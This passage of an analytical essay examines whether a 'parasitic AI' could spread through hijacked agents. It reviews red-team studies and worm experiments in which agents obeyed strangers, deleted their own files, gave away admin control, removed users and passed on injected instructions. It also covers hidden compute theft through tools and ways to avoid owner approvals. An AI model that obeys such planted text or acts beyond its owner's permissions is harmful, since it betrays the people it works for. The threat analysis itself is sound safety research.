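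Such spread inside companies is plausible even where nobody has deliberately connected the agents. Reid and colleagues found in consultations with Australian industry that organizations rarely build systems of coordinating agents, apart from coding tools that start helper agents. But agents working for different employees may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

Many agents may also have the same owner. Reid and colleagues mention that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. Suppose 0.5% of owners grant a particular right, and each owner gives all their agents the same access. The chance of finding that right among 500 hosts is 92% if every host has a different owner, but only 22% if the hosts belong to 50 owners.

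Rights can also cluster in the same hosts. If the 0.5% of hosts that hold one administrative right also hold the other two, the chance of finding all three rises from 77% to 92%. But then a single host can do the whole job, so combining hosts adds nothing.

A parasite could sometimes keep using a right that its host's owner has withdrawn, if the host doesn't recheck its permissions. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent doesn't check again and closes a deal above the new limit.

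### What strangers got agents to do

Whether hosts can borrow one another's access depends largely on how agents treat requests from outsiders. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in February 2026 with six OpenClaw agents. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and broad control of its own virtual machine. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

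The agents did most of what strangers asked unless it looked plainly harmful. They ran commands, moved files and revealed what was on their machines. When a stranger claimed to be short of time, one agent provided a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to disclose a Social Security number but forwarded the entire email that contained it.

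When a researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner in a channel where the two had already spoken, the agent checked the account number behind the name and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the same agent accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative control.

In the case most like a parasitic AI, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for the chat server, and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions. The agent refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal and eventually succeeded in every case. The agent removed people from the server, which the researcher had no right to do, and tried to persuade other agents to shut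 down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

Like a confused deputy, that agent used its access on behalf of somebody who lacked it. It also passed the instructions on. But a person had chosen the target and revised the wording. A parasite would have to get a host to do both, and the host might refuse.

The agents firmly refused other requests. One declined to broadcast a disguised message that told other agents to give away their identifiers and spread a false alarm. Agents also refused to forge a sender's address or to edit stored emails directly, though the agent asked to edit the emails was technically able to. When a stranger emailed two agents and claimed to be their real owner, both rejected the claim, but they checked it only by asking whoever controlled the account that the stranger said had been stolen.

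Agents can also warn one another. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. When the agents later discussed the requests in a shared channel, the one that had refused persuaded the other to stop helping with such requests. Shapira and colleagues could find no record of this decision in the second agent's memory files, so it may not have lasted. Still, a channel that lets hosts pool their access could also spread suspicion of the parasite.

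In another case, one agent taught another how to download research papers. The second agent had no browser, so it couldn't use some of the advice, but an alternative web address worked. Such advice can help a host make better use of the access it already has, but it can't supply a tool that the host's machine lacks. An agent allowed to install software may be able to add one.

*Agents of Chaos* was a search for weaknesses, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often agents comply. The researchers also let untrusted people contact the agents directly, against OpenClaw's advice, and gave the agents more control over their machines than the default settings do. The agents tended to wait for instructions, even when told to act independently, so a parasite that needed several of them to act in turn might wait a long time.

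### How much access agents already have

Surveys suggest that many organizations give their agents more access than the agents need. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In it, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, and 81% agreed that a manipulated agent could reveal credentials. Aembit, a company that sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures may overstate the problem. Okta, another vendor, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorized to do.

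Baron also found that 43% of organizations run agents through shared accounts and 31% let them act under a human user's identity. If ten agents share an account, hijacking one gives the parasite all of that account's access, and hijacking the other nine adds no more. An owner who discovers the hijack can cut off all ten by disabling the account, but this also stops their useful work.

Cutting off access may take time, because 68% of respondents couldn't very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. About half said they could disable an agent's identity or revoke its session, while 7% had no clear way to cut it off. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials for a single task would reduce how much each hijacked agent adds to the AI's combined access.

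Agents increasingly use tools that take actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, instead of only reading information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that the share of use going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them are used for tasks with moderate stakes, but tools for financial transactions are spreading quickly. The study measured use by downloads, which don't show what owners later let the tools do. Many of the tools also control a whole browser or computer. An agent with such a tool can potentially use any website where its owner is logged in, so a list of its official permissions may understate what it can access.

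People still supervise much of this activity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million actions that agents took through the company's API. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Baron found that 53% of organizations require human approval or review for sensitive actions. A request that surprises the owner could therefore fail and also expose the hijack.

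But a parasite could look for owners who don't check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. If 40% of the holders in the earlier example work without approvals, the chance of finding a usable holder for a given right falls from 92% to 63%, and the chance of covering all three rights falls to 25%. Approval is therefore a much stronger defense when a plan needs a particular agent than when any holder will do.

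### One credential leads to another

In August 2025, intruders published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. On computers that installed them, the malicious code tried to use the owner's AI coding tools to search for passwords, keys and other secrets. The intruders later used some of the stolen credentials to expose private code repositories. In terms of the model, access to a developer's machine was R₀, and the repositories belonged to R₁.

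The Nx attack is weaker evidence that hosts can combine different kinds of access. Ordinary malware started the AI tools and could already read many of the same files, so the tools mainly helped with the search. The machines didn't need to coordinate, because the stolen secrets went to people who decided how to use them. A parasitic AI would have to store what it found somewhere its hosts could reach, and one of those hosts would have to recognize what each credential gave access to.

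### Taking computing without breaking a rule

A parasite doesn't need rare permissions to take computing power, because every agent has some. Zhang, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *LeechHijack* (2025) with tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. Their malicious tool does what it advertises, but its response also contains an unrelated task, which the agent works on as if it were part of its job. The attacker receives the result. The agent's owner still gets the right output and pays for the extra computing.

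The attack succeeded 77.25% of the time on average across four families of models, and increased the agents' resource use by 18.62%. Zhang and colleagues argue that it would be hard to detect with existing checks, because the tool never exceeds its permissions. An owner's bill normally varies from day to day, so a rise of this size could go unnoticed for a while.

Stolen computing adds up almost perfectly, because it doesn't matter which owner supplies it. If 500 agents each did 18.62% more work, the extra would equal the normal use of about 93 agents. A parasite could use this to search files, write messages or try a problem many times. But more computing wouldn't give it a right that its hosts lack, such as the authority to sign documents. LeechHijack depends on a program that the attacker has published and a server that sends out new tasks. A parasite made only of text would need a host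 or a shared store to send out the tasks.

### Harms that need access few agents have

The union of ordinary permissions is easily large enough for crime. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The most serious harms generally need access that organizations seldom give to agents. No survey covers most of these rights, so the last column below is a rough judgment:

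| Harm | Access it needs | Do agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, or theft of one owner's files | A mail account or file access | Very often |
| A tampered release of widely used software | The right to publish that software | Some coding agents do, often with human review |
| A very large bank transfer | Rights to create and approve payments at the same company | Rarely, and a person usually has to approve |
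| Copying a leading AI model's weights | Access deep inside the company that trained it | Very rarely outside that company |
| Making a dangerous pathogen | A laboratory, materials, and people or machines to do the work | Practically never |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Military authority and physical controls | No publicly known case |

Publishing software is the most worrying of these, because one malicious release can expose the credentials of everybody who installs it. In Baron's survey, 35% of organizations had agents that interact with their development pipelines, the systems that test and release code. Not all of those agents can publish, but a parasite would need only one that can, at a company with many users.

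If only a person holds a right, a host could try to deceive that person. It could write from a colleague's real account and imitate the colleague's past messages. In a further test after the two weeks, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and got the agent to send a false emergency warning to its whole mailing list. Within minutes, several recipients wrote to ask about it. A parasitic AI that sent such a message would rely on the recipient acting before asking about it.

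## Whether a goal survives being copied from host to host

Even if a parasitic AI's hosts had all the access a plan required, they would still have to keep working toward the same goal. Each new host relies on another agent to pass the goal on, and that agent may quote it exactly, restate it, leave part of it out or never mention it. The self-copying injections that OpenAI's GPT-Red found each involved a single agent, but several other experiments in 2026 followed a text through a series of hosts.

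Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments for *Mind Viruses*, published in August. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Some of their texts carried an ideology, such as a love of whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, or the supremacy of AI or of one country. Others told agents to take a specific action. It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write variations on a set of texts, kept the ones that spread best, and repeated the process over many generations.

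### A coding team

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers put the text in one agent's standing instructions and gave that agent only one tool, which sent messages to its teammates. At the end, the other five learned that they were about to lose their context and had one more turn to write in their memory files. Another model scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning the notes clearly argued for the ideology as the agent's own.

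The harmless ideologies spread on almost every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not at all among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The goal could change what a team did. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had taken up the whale text began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no email. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash agents abandoned their assignment to pursue AI supremacy. Agents with harmful ideologies often discussed how to convert or "purge" teammates who hadn't joined them. More dangerous actions were rare. Only one of 20 trials included a network command aimed at the cloud platform beneath the sandbox.

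The first agent, which could keep sending messages throughout, did most of the persuading. When the researchers let it contact only one teammate, which could then contact the others, the text usually got no further than that teammate. The coding experiment is therefore better evidence that one agent can convert others than that those converts will go on to convert more agents without it.

### A chain of agents that lose their context

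The second experiment focused more on copying. Each agent had its own machine, an empty memory file and an identity file, SOUL.md, with OpenClaw's default contents. The researchers put the text in the first agent's identity file and connected it to a clean agent. The two could exchange messages for ten turns each, and only their files remained after the session ended. If a judge model judged that the second agent's files now held the text and would lead it to spread the text again, that agent went on to meet a new clean agent. Each step is called a hop. The researchers ran many pairs at every hop and estimated the infection rate from the share of clean agents that became infected.

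Four action texts spread well on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each had agents do one of four things: create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark the user's code, delete files from the user's home folder, or download and run a program from an unknown source. The infection rate dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed about the same. A fifth text, meant to steal secrets, had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5.

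How well a host passed on an action text depended mainly on where it had saved it:

| Where the host kept the text | Share of hosts | Next agent infected | Host failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The identity file loads automatically, but a host that had saved the text in another file had to open that file and decide that the text mattered, and usually the host never brought the subject up. For the text to keep spreading, each host has to infect at least one other on average. This takes meetings with about two agents at a 55% success rate and about six at 17%.

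*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, the cross-platform study from May 2026, found that agents followed planted text less often when it came from files in the system prompt, where SOUL.md goes, than when the harness added it to the user's part of the prompt, as it does with lists of scheduled tasks. This seems to conflict with what Papadopoulos and colleagues found about identity files, but they compared a file that loads automatically with files that mostly don't, while the May study compared two places where a file can load automatically. Both results fit the view that planted text works best when the host doesn't have to look for it. The May study describes compliance only as "high" or "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

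### How the goal faded

For the ideological texts, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured infection and belief separately over ten hops. An agent counted as infected if its files held something it was likely to pass on, whether or not the original idea survived. To measure belief, the researchers asked the agent questions that might reveal the ideology. For instance, they might ask an agent with the AI welfare text for tips on shutting down a group of outdated agents. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 2.

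For many of the texts, the ideology score fell from hop to hop while the infection rate stayed the same. One text began as a call for AI rights and ended as a custom of treating the next agent as real, with no position on rights. Another promoted American dominance by arguing that agents depend on American technology, but after several hops it was a note about relying on Linux and a common type of processor. The AI supremacy text let humans set goals but claimed that AI was better at deciding how to pursue them. Later hosts did nearly the opposite of taking over, keeping a log and waiting for humans to give them a goal.

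The researchers give two reasons for this drift. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite their default identity file, so the new ideas blended with its advice about being helpful. Each agent also retold the message in its own words and tended to make it more acceptable to itself. The second tendency is particularly damaging to a harmful goal, because the changes push the text in the same direction, toward what the host model was already willing to do.

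Some texts did keep their ideology through ten hops, because the evolutionary search had added instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash would often replace its whole identity file with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less likely to do so, and the texts that worked on it relied on additional files instead. The action texts also contained instructions to copy them exactly, which probably explains why their infection rates were so steady.

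Many of the texts resembled the "spiral personas" of 2025, with talk of consciousness, memory and resonance. This style seems to help harmful ideologies spread, but they can spread without it. Most models used it from the start when the researchers asked them to write a self-spreading text, so the style comes largely from the model that writes the text.

### Models, tasks and warnings

The texts spread easily in the default chain because most of the agents had nothing else to do. When the researchers gave them coding tasks, infection fell, mainly because hosts focused on the project files and failed to mention the text. A parasitic AI's hosts would nearly always have other work, so the coding results may be a better guide to its prospects than the main results. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers described the other agents as contacts on a social network. Agents with an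 empty identity file were easier to infect than those with the default one, but giving an agent a vivid personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect it from the action texts.

Susceptibility varied widely between models, and differences in ability did not fully explain it. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less so when its identity file was empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the text in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent.

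A short warning in the identity file had nearly the same effect. It described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to do anything it was also asked to pass on. None of the action texts spread among agents with this warning, and the clean agent often persuaded the infected one to remove the text. The researchers then tried to evolve texts that could overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had got past the first hop. All the successful texts had relied on an open request to spread them, which a forewarned agent can easily recognize. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated text might get around the warning, but expect that small changes to the warning would restore the defense.

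They also looked for mind viruses among 1.4 million posts that agents had made on Moltbook up to March 18, 2026. After setting aside a large spam campaign, they identified about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors as attempts to start one. None was very successful. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted on matching schedules produced most of the messages. A few other agents followed the instructions to repost, but nobody seems to have copied from them, and the activity stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, perhaps because people took an interest in it.

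On a private imitation of Moltbook, the researchers couldn't evolve a text that infected an agent at the second hop. Hosts mixed the message with the philosophical posts around it, and their reposts were too vague to infect other agents. The researchers had some success only after they let a conventional program rewrite the identity file. One text then completed a hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, but they didn't test whether it could go further.

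### How long text persisted in other experiments

A text can stay in one host's files for a long time without being copied. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the worm that an earlier version of the paper called ClawWorm. In all 90 trials, text that an agent had written into its configuration file was still there after five restarts. The agents carried out the text's instructions after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had arrived. These trials used Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant of the five it tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to delete such text, which suggests that the worm would persist less reliably on other hosts.

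Chains of agents were less dependable. Zhang and colleagues followed 30 chains for each of three ways of passing on the worm, up to a limit of five hops:

| How the text reached the next agent | Average number of hops | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|
| A skill published in a marketplace | 4.8 | 96% |
| A fixed web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| A message the host typed out itself | 3.0 | 74% |

The web page and the skill gave every agent the same text. When hosts typed it out themselves, orders gradually turned into suggestions and the instructions became vaguer. The two fixed sources make the worm more durable, but defenders can take them down.

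The worm could also spread from hosts that refused to run its harmful command after a restart. With Kimi K2.5, the worm's text got into the configuration file in 65% of trials and spread onward in 55%, but the command ran in only 48%. A defender who looked only for harmful commands would miss some of these hosts.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* tracked its worm for three hops within each of three agent frameworks and three hops between frameworks. The worm's texts were optimized to keep their meaning when an agent summarized or paraphrased them. This preserved more of the instructions to save and spread the text, but strong compression still changed the exact wording. The paper reports only the general trend, and three hops are too few to show whether a goal would last.

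*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) removed direct contact between agents. In its 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants affected one another only through the documents that people asked them to read and write. In the main experiment, a host sent each new document to the attacker's server, which added a clean copy of the text. The text reached a fourth hop in 24% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% with Kimi K2.6, 61% with GPT-OSS-120B and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For dangerous goals, such as weakening a security control, the figure for GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 8%.

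Even with the server's help, an assistant could take up the goal without keeping the instructions for spreading it. Among assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% took up the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on. The opposite happened with the fading ideologies in *Mind Viruses*, where the habit of copying lasted longer than the goal.

A further test without the server is closer to a parasitic AI's situation. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a different model from those in the main experiment. The text reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. After correcting for runs that ended too early to tell, *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates that a chain had a 73% chance of continuing at each hop. The rate in *AgentWorm* for agents that typed out the worm was 74%, but the experiments differ too much for the match to mean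 much. If the 73% rate held, about 4% of chains would last another ten hops, although a host can start several chains at once.

Most of the loss in that test occurred because hosts left the text out of the documents they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. When they did include it, the instructions for spreading it were word for word the same in 72% to 80% of cases. In *Mind Viruses*, hosts that kept the text outside their identity files had also mostly failed to mention it. Omission may harm a long-term plan less than paraphrase, because it ends only one line of copies, whereas a bad paraphrase produces a host that goes on recruiting for a different goal.

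The text could also persist in documents. In a larger simulation with the server, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of that run's 30 infections. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps, then resumed when somebody's assistant read an old file. Clearing the assistants' memories alone would not have ended either outbreak.

The chatbot persona that directed the fine-tuning of GPT-4o in April 2026 persisted in another way, in a model's weights. The copy was so similar that the original had trouble telling the two apart. Weights don't change when a session ends, so such a persona would not drift as notes do. But the experiment copied the persona directly to a new model instead of through a long series of hosts, so it provides little evidence of how the persona would fare over months of work.

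### Exact copying or restating

These results leave a parasitic AI with a dilemma. Exact copying preserves a plan but leaves no way to revise it, so if the plan relies on an account that has since closed, every later host will receive the same useless instruction. A host that restates the plan can correct it, but the next host may be unable to tell a correction from a mistake.

Suppose that each copy keeps a fixed share of the plan's content and that later hosts never recover what has gone missing. The share left after n copies is the fidelity of one copy raised to the power n:

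| Fidelity of each copy | After 20 copies | After 100 copies | After 365 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically nothing |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 69% |

A plan can reach many hosts through few successive copies. If every host passed the text to two new ones, 17 successive copies would reach more than 220,000 agents, the number of OpenClaw instances in early 2026. If each copy kept 95% of the plan, the last hosts would still have 42% of it. Preserving a plan over a long time is harder, because a host that rewrites its notes once a day makes 365 copies in a year. The host could avoid the loss by keeping the plan in a file it never edits, but then it would never update the plan.

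Papadopoulos and colleagues saw both kinds of copying when they ran their four action texts for 20 hops. They deleted every file except the identity file between sessions so that they could track changes to the text. All four texts survived. Two ended mostly unchanged because altered versions kept dying out. The other two changed considerably, and some of the new versions infected agents more often than the original had. A few versions included an invitation for later hosts to rewrite them. Restating a text can therefore make it spread better, but nothing in the experiment rewarded a better plan.

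### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a limit in 1971 on how much information self-copying molecules can preserve. It can serve as a rough guide for text. Imagine a text of L lines, with a chance u that any given line changes when an agent copies it. The whole text comes through unchanged with probability (1 − u)^L, which is about e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose also that the original produces s times as many copies as the altered versions do. It can hold its own against them only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which gives:

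L < ln(s)/u

With a 1% error rate per line and a fivefold advantage, a text of about 160 lines can last. In a longer text, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the original is lost among its altered copies. Reducing the error rate helps much more than making the text more infectious. An error rate of 0.1% would raise the limit to about 1,600 lines, while doubling the advantage to tenfold would raise it only to 230. At 80 characters a line, 160 lines come to 12,800 characters, so copying errors could limit a plan's length before OpenClaw's 20,000-character cap on a startup file did.

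The error rate and the advantage in this example are invented, and several of the analogy's assumptions fit agents poorly. It treats errors as independent, but an agent may drop a whole section at once. It also assumes that any change costs the text its entire advantage and that nobody reverses a change. Many different wordings of an instruction work equally well, and a capable model can sometimes work out what a damaged line must have meant, so a plan might survive more errors than the formula allows. But the formula also leaves out the steady pull toward what the host model finds acceptable, which could make the plan less likely to survive. If a host copies the file with an ordinary software command instead of typing it out, there are practically no errors and the limit hardly matters.

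The greatest difficulty for a long-term strategy may be getting an advantage s above 1. Selection protects a line only if the text spreads less well without it. That is true of a request to save the text in the identity file, but probably not of a paragraph about what to do next year. If versions with and without that paragraph spread equally well, s is 1, its logarithm is zero, and selection can't preserve the paragraph, however short it is. Selection didn't protect the ideologies that faded in *Mind Viruses*, because infection stayed just as high without them. Papadopoulos and colleagues found more durable texts by scoring each candidate partly on whether its hosts still held the ideology. A parasitic AI would have to rely on its hosts for this scoring, for instance by having them check their copies against an original in a shared store.

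## How a long plan could proceed when no host holds all of it

A parasitic AI might carry out a long plan without any host knowing all of it, by relying on a written record or on the visible state of its work. A crew can similarly finish a house that none of the builders could draw from memory, because the drawings stay on the site and the builders can see from the half-built walls what comes next.

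### What external memory makes possible

In principle, a long plan can proceed even if the context window is small. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation that a computer can.

Without such a memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same answer to the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A finite automaton can't even check whether the brackets match in a text of unlimited length. Schuurmans added a memory that can grow without limit and a simple program that repeats three steps:

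1. Fetch the next instruction from memory and fill in the stored values it refers to.
2. Give the result to the model as a prompt.
3. Save any new values in the model's output, including which instruction comes next.

Schuurmans then wrote 15 instructions that make the model simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can simulate any other. The machine has 15 states and reads one of two symbols at each step. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 cases to check. Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, gave the right output in all 29 with its randomness turned off. Every computation on the machine is a sequence of these cases, so the 29 checks complete the proof.

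At each step the model receives only one instruction and one symbol. A plan could therefore proceed even if it were far too long for the model to read at once. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model can also be computationally universal without a separate memory if it can keep generating text indefinitely. The version with external memory is closer to the situation of hosts, because they lose their context when a session ends.

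But the proof assumes that the model never makes a mistake. Schuurmans called the model's behavior "brittle", because some other models failed and even this one couldn't reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". If a host makes an average of one error in 10,000 steps, a computation of 100,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing without an error.

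The theorem also puts no limit on how long the work takes. At one second per step, a million steps take more than 11 days, and a machine with two symbols needs a great many steps to do anything useful. The proof assumes that the program calls the model again after every step and that nobody else can write to the memory. In practice, a host may refuse, its owner may end the session, or a stranger may edit the memory.

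### Splitting a 24-hour task

Suppose a task would take a skilled person 24 hours and the host model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours. Under the simple half-life formula, one long session has a 12.5% chance of success. If three hosts each do an eight-hour piece with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5³, which is also 12.5%, so splitting the task doesn't improve the odds by itself.

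The gain comes from checking. If somebody can tell whether a piece has failed and a host can retry it once, each piece succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%, and all three succeed 0.75³ = 42% of the time. The work also has to pass between hosts twice. If each handoff preserves what matters 90% of the time, the chance that the whole plan succeeds falls to 0.42 × 0.9² = 34%.

This figure is still well above 12.5%, but it depends on a perfect check and a second attempt independent of the first. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the figure drops to 28%. It drops further if the second host makes the same mistake as the first, which is likely when both run on the same model.

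Handoffs matter more as the project gets longer. A 240-hour project, or six weeks of full-time work, has 30 eight-hour pieces. With up to five attempts at each piece, the hosts would complete all 30 about 39% of the time. If each of the 29 handoffs between pieces succeeded 90% of the time, the chance of finishing the project would fall to less than 2%, unless later hosts could recover what earlier ones had left out.

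In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured such losses in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent made eight attempts at a game and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents made one attempt each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four attempts.

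For the two strongest models, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 87% to 89% of the time, close to the 90% in the example. But a plan usually depends on more than one fact. If it needs five, and each independently has an 88% chance of staying right through a handoff, the chance that all five do is only 53%.

The agents passed on conclusions fairly well but were poor at reaching new ones. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time. Some rules became clear only after several attempts, and by then earlier agents had left observations out of their notes whose importance they couldn't yet see. Asking for a more structured note made little difference.

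Notes of the same length helped much more when their writer had access to the full record. They recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the ten games where each had lost most. A new agent that received the entire record did about as well as one that had made all the attempts itself. A parasitic AI may therefore lose little by switching hosts, if the complete record survives somewhere and the new host has room to read it.

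### Four arrangements

A parasitic AI could divide knowledge of the plan between its hosts and their surroundings in four ways:

| Arrangement | What a host must know | Effect of losing hosts | Effect of losing the store | Revising the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy carries the whole plan | The plan and how far it has got | Any remaining copy can continue | None, because there is no store | Hard, because every copy needs the change |
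| A shared store holds the plan | Where the store is, and one piece of the work | Unfinished pieces need redoing | The plan and its record disappear | Easy, if hosts agree on who may change it |
| Each host works out the next step | The goal and the visible state of the work | Reasons and failed attempts disappear | Any work kept there disappears | Happens at every step |
| Traces prompt further work | How to respond to a trace | Little, if other hosts come by | The work stops or starts again | There is no plan, only traces and responses to change |

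Giving every host the whole plan provides the best protection against cleanups. If owners removed the text from 99% of 1,000 hosts, ten complete copies would remain. But the copies wouldn't show which steps other hosts had completed, so several hosts might carry out the same step, or all of them might wait for another to do it. If a host changed its copy, later hosts could inherit either version of the plan.

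The long chains in *Mind Viruses* are the closest test of this arrangement. Their texts lasted for 20 hops, but each had hosts repeat a single action. A plan with many stages also needs a record of progress. That record keeps changing, and separate copies can't keep it consistent without contacting one another.

### A plan in a shared store

With a shared store, a host can do useful work while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the project. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, tried several versions of this when it had agents build a web browser.

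In the first version, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To avoid clashes, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or failed to release them, so 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. In a version without locks, agents made small, safe changes and none took on the difficult tasks.

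Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which a root planner takes the whole goal and hands parts of it to other planners, which may divide them again. A worker does one task without knowing about the larger system, then sends back its results along with any concerns or unexpected findings, which the planner can use to change what happens next. An earlier version fixed the whole plan in advance, and agents that went in a bad direction couldn't correct themselves until the next round.

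The browser system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Willison reports that about 2,000 agents were running at its peak and that the project has nearly 30,000 commits, or saved sets of changes. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens across this and other long projects. The result was a working demonstration, but Lin (2026) writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software".

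In July 2026, Cursor compared its old system with a new one on another task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation. Both had the same models and time limit. The new system, running on Grok 4.5, passed 80% of a hidden set of tests within four hours. The old one had so much trouble that Cursor had to pause it before its second hour. According to Hyrax's *Harness > Model* (2026), the new system eventually passed every test with each of four combinations of models, at costs between $1,339 and $10,565.

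The models were the same, so this comparison shows how much the results depend on the software that coordinates the agents. Cursor could redesign that software and wrote its own system for storing code. A parasitic AI would have to describe in text how its hosts should coordinate, and hope that they followed the instructions.

Cursor's browser project also had a root planner responsible for the entire goal, so its workers are evidence only that most participants can do without the plan. If a hijacked agent served as root planner and its owner removed the hijacking text, another agent would have to take over using what was in the store. The replacement would need the reasons for the current plan as well as the list of tasks.

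### Working from the goal and the visible state

Anthropic's C compiler is better evidence that a project can proceed without a central planner. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch.

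Every session began with a fresh context and the same overall goal. No agent coordinated the others. Each agent looked at the shared repository, read progress notes from earlier sessions, and usually chose what seemed the most obvious next task. It claimed the task by adding a small text file, so that another agent would choose something else.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced a compiler with 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. A series of short-lived agents can therefore complete a large piece of work even if none of them has read all of it.

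The arrangement stopped working when the next step was obvious to every agent. While trying to compile Linux, all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files in each test. A failure then pointed to a fault in the remaining files, so different agents could work on different faults.

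Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to catch this. The compiled programs still ran slowly, and the agents couldn't make one part of the Linux startup code small enough, so the compiler called GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations but only partly succeeded.

The agents also had notes to read. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested how well a new agent could continue without notes. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software repair tasks. Each new agent received the original task and the half-finished files, either alone or with the first agent's notes or log.

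At the 110 points where the repair was still incomplete, successors with only the files finished 14% to 24% of the tasks, depending on their model. With the most helpful kind of notes or log, they finished 24% to 28%. Notes or logs saved effort more consistently, reducing the median number of actions by 20% to 59% across all 181 points. Successors with only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and begun a second repair, because the files didn't show what had failed.

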